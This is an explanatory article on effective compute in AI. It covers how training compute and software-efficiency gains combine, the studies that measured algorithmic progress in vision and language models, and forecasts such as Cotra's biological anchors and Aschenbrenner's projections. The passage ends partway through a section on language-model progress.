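# Effective compute: how fast it grows, and how many orders of magnitude separate human-level from vastly superhuman AI

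## What is effective compute?

Effective compute measures the computing power behind an AI system, adjusted for the quality of its software. Two developers can run the same chips for the same number of weeks and end up with very different systems because one has better algorithms or data. Effective compute expresses that difference in terms of hardware, so software that needs half the computation to reach a given level of ability counts as a doubling of the hardware. Forecasters like the measure because it combines hardware and software improvements in a single number whose growth they can estimate.

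### Training compute and what it buys

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training a network means running examples through it and correcting the parameters a little each time, and every correction costs arithmetic. Researchers count the arithmetic in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in the whole process. (The similar-looking FLOP/s is a speed, and describes a chip rather than a training run.)

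*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) gives a simple rule for estimating a language model's training compute. Running one token (a word or a piece of one) through the network takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating the corrections to the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six FLOP per parameter per token. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was roughly 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3×10^23 FLOP. Numbers this large are easier to compare in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, so a run of 10^26 FLOP is three OOMs larger than one of 10^23.

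Models are trained in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. In post-training, it is trained on narrower material to follow instructions, use tools and reason at length before it answers. Training compute should include both phases, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, points out that most published estimates of software progress mainly reflect pre-training because developers release so little about the compute they use for post-training.

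How much does extra compute help? Kaplan and colleagues trained language models ranging from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion and recorded each one's loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. Where compute was the only limit, the loss followed a power law:

loss ∝ (training compute)^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is an 11% cut. Each further tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by 11%, so halving the loss takes six OOMs, or a million times the compute. A fitted formula of this kind is called a scaling law, and it holds only over a limited range. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, adds a floor below which the loss cannot fall, and treats the law as a local empirical model because the slope differs between experimental settings.

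Multiplying compute by the same factor reduces the loss by about the same percentage each time. Going from 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP helps about as much as going from 10^25 to 10^26, although the second step takes a hundred times more compute. So compute is best plotted on a logarithmic axis, where every tenfold increase takes up the same width.

Loss is not the same thing as being able to do useful work, but a similar pattern shows up in test results. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) into one capability number per model. They then described capability as a straight line in the logarithm of compute:

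capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the return to extra compute and b is the quality of the software. The direct evidence on k is thin, because estimating it requires models that share a training recipe but differ in size, and there was enough data for only three such families, all from Meta's LLaMA series, with four models in each. Still, the straight line fairly summarizes what researchers have seen so far, and the idea of effective compute depends on something like it.

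### The definition

On a graph with the logarithm of training compute on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis, a given training recipe traces a rising line. If someone finds a better way to filter the training data, the new recipe reaches every level of capability with less compute, so its line lies to the left of the old one. The horizontal distance between the two lines is the compute-efficiency gain, the factor by which the better software cuts the compute needed for a given capability.

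The same graph also shows what happens if the developer keeps the compute budget as it was. The new recipe then lands at a higher point. To get that high with the old recipe, the developer would have needed the old budget multiplied by the compute-efficiency gain. Hence the definition, as Epoch AI gives it:

effective compute = training compute × compute-efficiency gain

The algebra confirms the picture. Suppose better software raises the constant in Ho and colleagues' equation from b to b + Δb, and call the actual compute F. The old software matches the new system when its own compute, F*, satisfies

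k log F* + b = k log F + b + Δb

which gives F* = F × e^(Δb/k), with natural logarithms. F* is the effective compute and e^(Δb/k) is the compute-efficiency gain. The gain does not contain F, so under this equation it is the same for a small training run as for a huge one.

If a training run uses 10^26 FLOP and software 30 times as efficient as that of a reference year, its effective compute is 30 × 10^26 = 3×10^27 reference-year FLOP. A developer using the reference-year software would need 3×10^27 actual FLOP to train an equally good system. In base-10 logarithms, the software gain adds about 1.5 to 26, giving about 27.5.

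Forecasters sometimes describe better software as adding to the compute available and sometimes as lowering the compute required. These descriptions are equivalent, because if a milestone would have taken 3×10^27 FLOP in the reference year and now takes 10^26, then 10^26 FLOP today counts as 3×10^27 FLOP of effective compute.

Because the logarithms add, "six OOMs of effective compute" can come from any mix of hardware and software gains that sums to six. A developer might get three OOMs from more chips and three from better software, or all six from software while the stock of chips stays frozen. The arithmetic doesn't show whether the second route is physically and practically possible.

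### What the definition takes for granted

An effective compute figure such as 3×10^27, like the claim "thirty times as efficient", is meaningless without a reference year or reference method. Moving the reference to a later year, when software was ten times better, lowers every figure by one order of magnitude. The gaps between systems stay the same, and most of the interesting questions are about those gaps.

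The definition also needs a way to tell when two systems are equally capable, and the result can depend on the test used. Training data heavy in computer code will produce a larger efficiency gain on a programming test than on a test of general knowledge. Models also soon score close to 100% on single benchmarks, after which further improvements barely show in the scores.

Two broader measures have become common. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses Ho and colleagues' method to combine many benchmarks into one scale. Its units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The time horizon, from the evaluation group METR, is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes with 50% success. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR times people on a set of tasks, fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the human time, and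 finds where the curve crosses 50%.

Neither scale has obvious units. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to an IQ scale, where modelling assumptions determine the size of the intervals, so ten points in one part of the scale may not be the same increment as ten points in another. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found something similar in METR's data, where going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

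This objection matters much less for measuring effective compute than for measuring how much more capable a tenfold increase in it makes a system. Measuring a compute-efficiency gain only requires knowing when two models are at the same height on the graph, and stretching or squeezing the vertical axis doesn't change that. (Estimates that assume a straight line, as Ho and colleagues' do, are more exposed to the objection.) But a gain in capability is measured in units of the vertical axis, so its size depends on how that axis is scaled.

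Finally, the lines on the graph have to be parallel. If better software also makes the line steeper, the gain grows with the size of the training run, so a figure like "30 times as efficient" is true only at a particular scale.

### Distillation

The formula gives a plainly misleading answer for one technique, distillation, in which a developer trains a large "teacher" model and then trains a smaller "student" to imitate the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. Those probabilities carry more information than the text alone, so the student learns quickly. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute, which moves it left on the graph by a factor of more than thirty.

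Distillation can reproduce the largest existing model's abilities with less compute, but a thirtyfold gain does not mean that a developer who uses as much compute as the teacher did will get a model worth thirty times that compute. If the teacher took 10^25 FLOP to train, a second run of 10^25 FLOP would have no better teacher to learn from. The gain is also partly a result of accounting, because analysts normally count only the student's compute. If the teacher's compute is included, DistilBERT took 103% of the original model's compute rather than 3%.

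Controlled experiments in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), with teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, support this reading with one qualification. In some runs the student ended up better than its teacher, so the teacher's level is not a strict ceiling. Past a certain point, though, better teachers produced worse students. Distillation beat ordinary training only below a certain data or compute budget, which rose with the size of the student, and only if the teacher already existed or had other uses.

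Distillation therefore reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability but doesn't create a new one. This helps explain how a follower can catch up with relatively little compute, but it is poor evidence about how soon the leader will move further ahead. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate of software progress because a student model's own training compute is only part of what went into it.

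### From efficiency studies to biological anchors

The idea took its present form around 2020. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that by 2019 an image classifier needed 44 times less training compute to match AlexNet, a landmark system of 2012. They also estimated the growth in effective training compute between 2012 and 2018, which they described as more speculative. Over that period, the compute in the largest training runs had grown about 300,000-fold, and their measure of efficiency had improved 25-fold. They multiplied the two to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute, or 6.9 OOMs, with 5.5 from compute and 1.4 from software.

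They explained that the product compares the cost of training the models of 2018 with the cost of "scaling up" the models of 2012 to the same level, using more compute, more parameters, more data and some tuning, but no new ideas. They suspected that 25 was too low, because a study of this kind begins only once a capability exists. DQN, a game-playing system from 2013, could easily have needed at least a thousand times more compute to reach the level of AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, and a study that starts from AlphaGo would not count that saving. If the comparison goes back as far as brute-force search, the factor becomes astronomical, and they cautioned that it might not mean much. Effective compute in general has the same limit. It is informative over stretches where the old software could conceivably have reached the goal, but loses its meaning when reaching the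 goal required a new idea.

In the same year Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built a full forecast on this conversion. In her draft report on "biological anchors", she estimated when a developer could afford the compute to train a transformative model, meaning one with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. As Epoch AI explains in its guide to the report, she first estimated how much compute the training would take with the algorithms of 2020, using the human brain as a reference point. Her median estimates ranged from about 10^28 FLOP, if training a model is like one person growing up, to about 10^41, if it is like the whole evolution of nervous systems. She put most of her weight on intermediate cases centred between 10^32 and 10^37. She then projected how quickly increased spending, cheaper chips and better algorithms would make this training affordable,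 and settled on 2050 as her median date.

She assumed that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years, or grow by about 30% a year. Her main source, the AlexNet study, implied a doubling time of 16 months. She chose a slower rate because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, but could not yet do so for a transformative model. She said she had spent the least time on this part of the forecast.

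It turned out to matter most. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, drawing on a 2025 review by John Crox, puts the actual rate at about 200% a year, which is a tripling. That agrees with a 2024 study of language models by Epoch AI, which found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved roughly every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. Over ten years, 30% annual growth multiplies efficiency by about 14, a little over one OOM, while a yearly tripling multiplies it by about 59,000, nearly five OOMs. Cotra had also capped the total software gain this century at between two and five OOMs, depending on the anchor. At a tripling per year, software would reach the lowest cap in about four years and the highest in about ten and a half.

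Astral Codex Ten attributes the error largely to the choice of task. By 2019, matching AlexNet was an easy problem on which researchers had already made the obvious improvements, and efficiency at the frontier was rising faster. The framework itself held up fairly well. In 2023, Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to allow for AI speeding up AI research. His version gave a median date of 2043 for artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that can do whatever people can do with their minds). When Crox used Epoch AI's newer compute and software figures in Davidson's version, the date moved to 2030.

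Later forecasters have kept effective compute but looked for a better way to set the requirement. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) extrapolates METR's time horizon to the point where AI could take over all of a leading developer's coding work, then estimates the effective compute needed to get there. This replaces the earlier approach of basing the requirement on the brain.

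## How are computing power and software gains added into one yearly figure?

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so its yearly growth factor is the product of their yearly growth factors. Estimating those two factors is harder, as is accounting for gains from post-training, which a forecaster can count under either one or mistakenly under both.

### Physical training compute

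Compute is the easier input to measure. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. It counts a model as frontier if it was among the five largest by training compute when it was released. At that rate compute doubles every 5.2 months, and it has risen about 10,000-fold over the period. Epoch AI finds a similar rate, 4.4× a year, since 2010 when it includes image models and other kinds. Its 2024 report found growth of 4× to 5× a year even among the top models of individual companies.

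A developer can get more compute by using more chips, running them for longer or using faster ones. Epoch AI measured all three and found that between 2018 and the time of its analysis, total compute grew about 4.2× a year. The number of chips grew 1.69× a year, the length of runs 1.53× and the speed of each chip 1.41×. These rates multiply to only about 3.6× because developers who disclose one of the three figures often don't disclose the others. On a logarithmic scale, the extra chips account for about 40% of the growth and the longer runs for a third.

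The same growth can also be split into higher spending and more performance per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training runs rises 3.5× a year, and that a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 1.49× as much performance each year. The product, 5.2×, is close to the measured trend of 5×, though partly by luck, because the 1.49× figure covers only the years since 2023. An older paper, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), found slower cost growth of 2.4× a year since 2016. On either estimate, most of the growth in compute comes from spending. The 5× already includes the gains from cheaper chips, so multiplying it by a further allowance for better hardware counts those gains twice.

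Longer training runs, one of the physical sources of growth, will soon stop contributing. Very long runs are uneconomic because a rival who starts later can use better chips and methods and still finish first. Epoch AI puts the sensible limit at about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach it around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. If chip numbers and chip speed then kept growing at their past rates, compute would grow by 1.69 × 1.41, or 2.4× a year. Developers could make up the difference by buying chips faster.

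### Training runs and company budgets since 2025

The 5× trend describes the largest training runs, which have not always produced the best models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Growth of 5× a year would have multiplied compute by 56 over the same period. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first OpenAI flagship to use less than its predecessor.

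The largest training run for which Epoch AI lists a compute figure is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, reports that Grok 4 was trained on more pre-training data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Other companies were using their compute for experiments to find the best training recipe before committing to a long and costly run.

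The size of single runs after that is hard to establish from outside because companies rarely publish the numbers. Even the estimates for older models are imprecise. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI used Anthropic's remark that the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to estimate a range of 1.1×10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. That range is nearly one OOM wide, equivalent to well over a year of growth at the trend rate.

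Growth in computing power is easier to track for whole companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates OpenAI's computing power from the electrical capacity of the data centres it rents, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Allowing for better chips, this implies that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4× a year, from the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips to about 1.7 million. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put the growth in compute spending at 4× a year for Anthropic and 3× for OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

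Spending growth of 3× to 4× is compatible with 5× growth in training runs but doesn't prove it. A dollar buys more computing power each year as chips improve, although a rise of about 30% in rental prices in early 2026 offset part of that gain. The budgets also pay for serving users and for experiments. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute, which includes experiments and final training runs, was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even though its flagship's final run probably got smaller that year.

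A training run large enough to stay on the old trend is physically possible. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision usual in training. If a developer gave the whole site to one run for a hundred days, with the chips averaging 40% of that speed, the run would use about 5×10^27 FLOP. That is ten times the compute used to train Grok 4, and close to what the largest run would use at the end of 2026 if compute grew 5× a year from Grok 4.

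In the longer run, the supply of chips limits growth. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The world's total tripled that year, and the two companies have been growing faster than that by taking a larger share. If they start from 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, they will hold about 80% of it within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips. Sustaining 4× a year from there would require capital spending on AI, already near $1 trillion a year, to more than double annually. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI has by then begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Growth of 5× a year, which fairly describes the past six years, is therefore doubtful for the 2030s.

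### Aschenbrenner's count

The best-known attempt to add compute and software gains together is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, counted half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year from compute and another half from algorithms, for a total of one OOM, or 10×, a year. From GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023, he found 3.5 to 4 OOMs of compute and one or two of algorithmic efficiency. He expected a jump of similar size by the end of 2027.

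To estimate algorithmic gains, Aschenbrenner relied mainly on Epoch AI's studies of image classifiers and language models, both of which gave about half an OOM a year. He also argued from prices, noting that GPT-4 cost about as much to use as GPT-3 had at its release, though it was far more capable. The cost of running a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, and under the scaling laws of the time the best number of parameters grows with the square root of training compute. Four OOMs of extra effective compute should therefore have made GPT-4 about two OOMs more expensive to run. Since the price barely changed, better algorithms must have offset those two OOMs, or half of the total. Aschenbrenner called this calculation naive, and it is, because a company can make a model cheaper to run without making it cheaper to train.

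His rate of one OOM a year gives a factor of 10,000 over four years, but his headline forecast was about 100,000. The difference comes from compute. He thought two further OOMs of compute were very likely by the end of 2027 and three were plausible, and the headline forecast uses three.

His growth rate for compute, half an OOM a year, was about right for the largest training runs but too fast for most leading models. If GPT-4 took about 2×10^25 FLOP, near the middle of the range he cites, that rate gives about 3×10^26 by July 2025. Grok 4 came in above that. Claude Opus 4, released two months earlier, was somewhat below the trend at a speculative 1.5×10^26, and most other leading models were far below it. His forecast for infrastructure was if anything cautious, since he expected a cluster equivalent to a million H100s in 2026 and Colossus 2 is 50% larger. Revenue has grown a little more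 slowly than he projected. He extrapolated from OpenAI's $2 billion a year in early 2024, with a doubling every six months. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's revenue at over $40 billion a year in August 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months.

The software half is much harder to check. Half an OOM a year is a factor of 3.2. Anson Ho of Epoch AI has since given a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, which is wide enough to fit almost any forecast. Ho's figure also includes post-training, which Aschenbrenner counted separately, in a third category.

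### Converting post-training into compute

Aschenbrenner called that third category "unhobbling". A freshly pre-trained model has abilities it cannot easily use, and fairly simple additions unlock them, such as training on human feedback, letting the model reason step by step before it answers, or giving it tools like a web browser. He expected large gains from these additions but left them off his graph of effective compute.

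In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues proposed a way to express software gains in terms of training compute, which they called the compute-equivalent gain. They compared a model's benchmark score with and without a technique, then estimated how much more training compute the model would have needed to reach the higher score without it. If tools raise a model's score from 40% to 50%, and similar models without tools gain ten points for every tenfold increase in training compute, then the tools are worth a factor of ten. For the techniques they surveyed, the gain was usually between 5× and 30×.

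Reasoning training has been the most important case since then. Until late 2024, most developers spent about a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Epoch AI estimates that the methods behind the first reasoning models let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, the cost of pre-training a model falls from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training stays at $2 million. The tenfold estimate is based on limited data and varies by benchmark.

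Like every compute-equivalent gain, this factor measures a one-time improvement, so a forecaster who wants a yearly rate has to decide how many years to spread it over. A tenfold gain adds one OOM if it happened in one year, or half an OOM (3.2×) a year if it took two. The early pace was also fast partly because this kind of post-training started with so little compute. By one estimate, developers could scale up that compute tenfold every four months. They can afford this while it makes up 1% of the budget, but two such increases bring it level with the original pre-training cost. Epoch AI therefore judged in September 2025 that the pace could not last much more than a year.

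Double counting happens in several ways. Benchmark-based estimates of software progress mostly test models that have already been through post-training, so they already include some of the gain from reasoning, and adding a separate line for reasoning counts that part twice. Prompting a model to reason step by step and training it to do so draw on much the same ability, so multiplying their separate gains overstates their combined effect. Once reasoning training uses a large share of the budget, its FLOP are included in training compute, so a forecaster who also credits the whole improvement to software counts it twice.

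Other compute can also go uncounted. When a large model writes training data for a smaller one, the large model's compute is easy to leave out, as the teacher model's is in distillation. Reasoning models also do more computation each time they answer a question, none of which is included in training compute.

### Adding it up

With compute growing 5× a year, the total depends mostly on the software rate. Software progress of 3× a year, about what studies of pre-training alone have found, gives a total of 15×. Ho's estimate of 10×, which includes post-training, gives 50×. The table shows how long six OOMs would take at these rates and at some slower ones.

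| Assumptions | Compute per year | Software per year | Total per year | OOMs per year | Years to six OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend compute, slower software | 5× | 3× | 15× | 1.18 | 5.1 |
| Trend compute, faster software | 5× | 10× | 50× | 1.70 | 3.5 |
| Aschenbrenner's rates | 3.2× | 3.2× | 10× | 1.00 | 6.0 |
| Run length stops growing, slower software | 2.4× | 3× | 7.2× | 0.86 | 7.0 |
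| Training compute flat, faster software | 1× | 10× | 10× | 1.00 | 6.0 |

Whether software improves 3× or 10× a year changes the wait for six OOMs by only about a year and a half, because compute adds 0.7 OOMs a year in both cases. Without compute growth, software alone would take six years to deliver six OOMs at 10× a year and twelve and a half at 3×. The software rate therefore matters most for the question of what AI could achieve on a fixed stock of chips. Aschenbrenner claims that in that situation automated researchers could fit five or more OOMs of algorithmic progress into a single year, which is far faster than any rate in the table.

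All these rows assume that the two rates are independent and constant. If some software improvements help only in larger runs, a slowdown in compute would lower the software rate too, and the fourth row would overstate growth.

Other forecasters' totals are mostly at the lower end. Davidson and Tom Houlden, who have modelled how fast AI research could progress once AI systems do it, use about 10× a year for recent progress. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses about 15×.

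Some forecasters give software's share of progress instead of a rate. The share is the fraction of the yearly OOMs that software supplies:

software share = log(software growth) / [log(software growth) + log(compute growth)]

If compute grows 5× a year and software improves 3×, software's share of progress is 41%. If software improves 10× instead, its share is 59%. Converting a share back to a rate requires knowing which compute trend the forecaster assumed. If software supplies 55% of progress while compute grows 4.5× a year, software is improving 6.3× a year, for a total of 28×. If compute grows 3× a year, the same 55% implies that software is improving only 3.8×. Software's share can also rise while its own growth rate stays the same, if compute growth slows.

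### Effective compute in company safety rules

Two developers have used multiples of effective compute to decide when a model needs new safety tests. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required new tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published that December, set the threshold at twofold. If effective compute grows 15× a year, a developer passes a fourfold threshold about every six months and a twofold threshold about every three months. At 50× a year, the intervals shrink to about four months and two months.

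Post-training poses the same problem for a threshold of this kind as for the forecasts, because it can make a model much more capable with little change in training compute. Anthropic's first policy therefore also required testing every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. The October 2024 revision kept the factor of four but lengthened the interval to six months. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped its multiple and adopted a framework that applies to every frontier model it plans to release, and to updates that turn out unexpectedly capable, regardless of the compute used.

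## How is software progress measured from past models?

Researchers infer software progress from existing models by estimating how much less compute a newer model needed to match an older one, because software quality has no direct measure like a parameter count or a FLOP total. They mostly use two methods. The first, from 2020, tracks how the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance changes over the years. The second, from 2022, fits a single formula to many models of different sizes and dates, then calculates the rate of improvement from its coefficients.

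### The compute needed to match AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown used the fixed-performance method to measure their 44-fold gain in image recognition. They tested on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with about 1.28 million training images.

They began by choosing the target. AlexNet puts the correct label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of test images, and this became the bar. They then gathered openly available code for about fifteen later image classifiers and trained nearly all of them from scratch, mostly with the settings that came with the code. For each model they noted how many passes through the training images it needed before it did at least as well as AlexNet. The compute followed from a multiplication:

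training compute = passes × images per pass × operations per image

Finally they took the cheapest model available at each date and measured how fast that minimum fell.

AlexNet took 90 passes through the training images, at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-b0, the 2019 model that needed the least compute, took 4 passes at 0.39 billion (its developers supplied the number of passes). Both used the same number of images, so that number cancels and the efficiency gain is (90 × 0.77) / (4 × 0.39), or 44-fold. Most of the gain came from fewer passes. GoogLeNet, which came between the two, needed 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet but 2.6 times as many operations per image, for a net gain of 4.3-fold.

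A 44-fold gain over seven years is about five and a half halvings of the compute required, or one roughly every 16 months. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* (2020), which presented the result to a wider public, compares the adjustment to correcting prices for inflation.

Measuring software progress in training operations rather than money excludes other kinds of progress. In the DAWNBench competition, entrants cut the cost of training a classifier to the level of ResNet-50, a stronger model than AlexNet, from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184 in less than a year. Some of that drop came from cheaper cloud computing, better chips and better use of those chips. The number of operations needed to reach the same level fell only tenfold in about four years.

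Newer models did not always need less compute to match AlexNet. VGG-11 reached a higher final accuracy but needed about 40% more compute to get to AlexNet's level. Training choices also affected the measured gains. When Hernandez and Brown lowered the learning rate more smoothly in the later models, the measured efficiency of many of them rose two- to fourfold. AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. This would lengthen the halving time by less than two months, because the halving time depends on the logarithm of the gain.

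Several features of the procedure make progress look slower than it was. Developers tuned the later models for the best final accuracy, not for reaching AlexNet's level quickly, and the AlexNet code was a modern version that probably trained better than the original. However, counting only the final training run makes progress look faster, because the factor of 44 leaves out the compute used in the automated search over many designs that produced EfficientNet.

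The same method gives very different rates on other tasks. In English-to-French translation, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, matched a 2014 system three years later with 61 times less compute, which means the compute needed halved every six months. In the board game Go, AlphaZero needed 8 times less compute to match its predecessor from a year earlier. Hernandez and Brown put less weight on the Go figure because it covers a short period and a single research group's work.

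### From halving times to yearly factors

Studies of software progress usually report a halving time, while forecasts usually need a yearly factor or a number of OOMs. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every T months, efficiency doubles 12/T times a year, so:

yearly factor = 2^(12/T)

OOMs per year = (12/T) × log₁₀ 2 ≈ 3.6/T

A halving time of 8 months gives a yearly factor of 2^1.5, or 2.8×, which is a gain of 0.45 OOMs a year. A halving time of 16 months gives 1.7×, or 0.23 OOMs. Cutting the halving time in half doubles the OOMs per year but squares the yearly factor, so modest disagreements about the halving time lead to large disagreements about the yearly factor.

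### One formula for many models

A single target uses little of the available evidence, and the answer may depend on the choice of target. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, therefore fitted one formula to the published results of many ImageNet models. They built on an existing dataset of 124 models and took at most three from any one paper. They excluded models designed by automated search and modern re-implementations of old models, which can include unnoticed later improvements.

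Their formula treats accuracy as the product of two terms, one for compute and one for data:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × log(compute)

D = β₁ + β_year × (year − 2012) + β_data × log(images)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Because the terms multiply, a shortage of either input limits accuracy, no matter how much of the other there is. The formula uses a model's release year to account for software, so if two models used the same compute and data but came out in different years, it attributes the expected difference in accuracy to better software.

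The doubling time follows from two of the coefficients. Doubling the compute raises C by α_compute × ln 2. Waiting T years at constant compute raises it by α_year × T. Software has therefore done the work of one doubling when the two are equal:

T = (α_compute / α_year) × ln 2

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated α_compute at 0.154 and α_year at 0.159, which gives 0.67 years, or about 8 months. Their headline figure is slightly longer, 8.95 months, because it is an average over many fits to randomly resampled versions of the data. The spread of those fits gives a 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.4 months, or anything from 10× a year down to 1.4×. (They also express the rate as about 101% a year. That is a continuously compounded rate, equivalent to 2.7× a year and not to a doubling.)

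The interval is wide because the dataset was small and most of its models were recent. Quite different sets of coefficients fitted the data about equally well, and a few per cent of the resampled fits gave estimates far from the rest. The formula also assumes that software improved at a constant rate. Erdil and Besiroglu chose this because they had too few models per year to estimate anything more flexible, and they warn against reading it as a finding.

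They also divided the credit for better accuracy among software, compute and data. Because these inputs interact, an analyst who upgrades an old model's software and then adds compute will generally assign different shares from one who does it in the opposite order. They therefore used the Shapley value, a tool from game theory that averages each input's contribution over every possible order. For most pairs of models, software received between 25% and 70% of the credit and compute between 30% and 55%. Software's share was 65% from AlexNet to ResNet-50 and 44% from AlexNet to ViT-H/14, a much larger and later model.

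### Why the two vision studies disagree

In one study of ImageNet, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 16 months, and in the other it halves every 9 months. Over ten years, the first rate gives a 180-fold gain and the second a 10,000-fold gain. Some forecasts of AI-run research use the ratio between the two figures.

A harder target produces a larger measured gain, because accuracy can't exceed 100% and an older recipe may level off well before that. At a low target, the older recipe is still improving with compute, so a moderate amount of extra compute makes up for its worse software. Once it has almost stopped improving, matching the new recipe takes an enormous amount of compute or is impossible. The choice of target wouldn't matter if the graph of capability against log compute showed straight, parallel lines for the two recipes.

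Erdil and Besiroglu used their fitted formula to show how strong this effect can be. On the stricter measure, which counts only a model's top guess, the halving time was 7.7 months for a target of 60% accuracy, 6.7 months for 80%, and 0.67 months for 88%, about the level of the best models trained without additional data.

An old performance target can also understate progress because researchers stop designing for a level of performance once they have passed it, and their new models are often too big to reach it with the least compute. When Hernandez and Brown shrank ResNet-50 to a size better suited to AlexNet's level, it reached that level with 2.1 times less compute. A method that follows the frontier measures improvements at the scale researchers designed them for.

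These mechanisms are real but probably don't explain the whole gap. AlexNet's accuracy on the stricter measure is about 63%, and at that level Erdil and Besiroglu's own formula gives a halving time of seven to eight months, compared with Hernandez and Brown's 16. Hernandez and Brown also repeated their measurement at ResNet-50's higher accuracy and got 17 months, which is if anything slower.

Erdil and Besiroglu also suggest that re-implemented old models benefit from modern software libraries. This explanation is less persuasive, because Hernandez and Brown counted operations, and a faster library performs the same operations in less time. A better way of setting AlexNet's starting parameters, which they do mention, could have reduced its operation count and made the gain look smaller. The gap could also be partly noise, because 16 months is well inside the interval of 3.55 to 25.4 months.

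### Language models from 2012 to 2023

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applied the statistical method to text. Cotra's critics took their eight-month figure from this study. Ho also led the later *Rosetta Stone* paper.

"Algorithmic progress in language models" compiles results for more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and adds new tests of another 25. The tests were WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, both made from Wikipedia articles, and the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. All three measure how well a model predicts the next token, and researchers had used them long enough to compare models from 2012 with models from 2023. The analysis required each model's loss, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training data, which were all known for only 231 models. A limit of three models per paper removed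 about 50 of these.

The starting point was a scaling law that separates the size of a model from the amount of data:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. Ho and colleagues supposed that better software makes each parameter and each token count for more as the years pass. A model with N parameters then performs like an older one with a larger number, its effective parameters, and the same goes for its data. With t for the number of years since a reference date, the formula becomes:

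loss = (A/N^α) × e^(−a·t) + (B/D^β) × e^(−b·t)

They dropped E because they could not estimate it precisely from their data, and checked that this made little difference. The yearly coefficients a and b measure software progress. Effective parameters grow at a continuous rate of a/α per year and effective data at b/β, by the same reasoning as in the vision study. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates.

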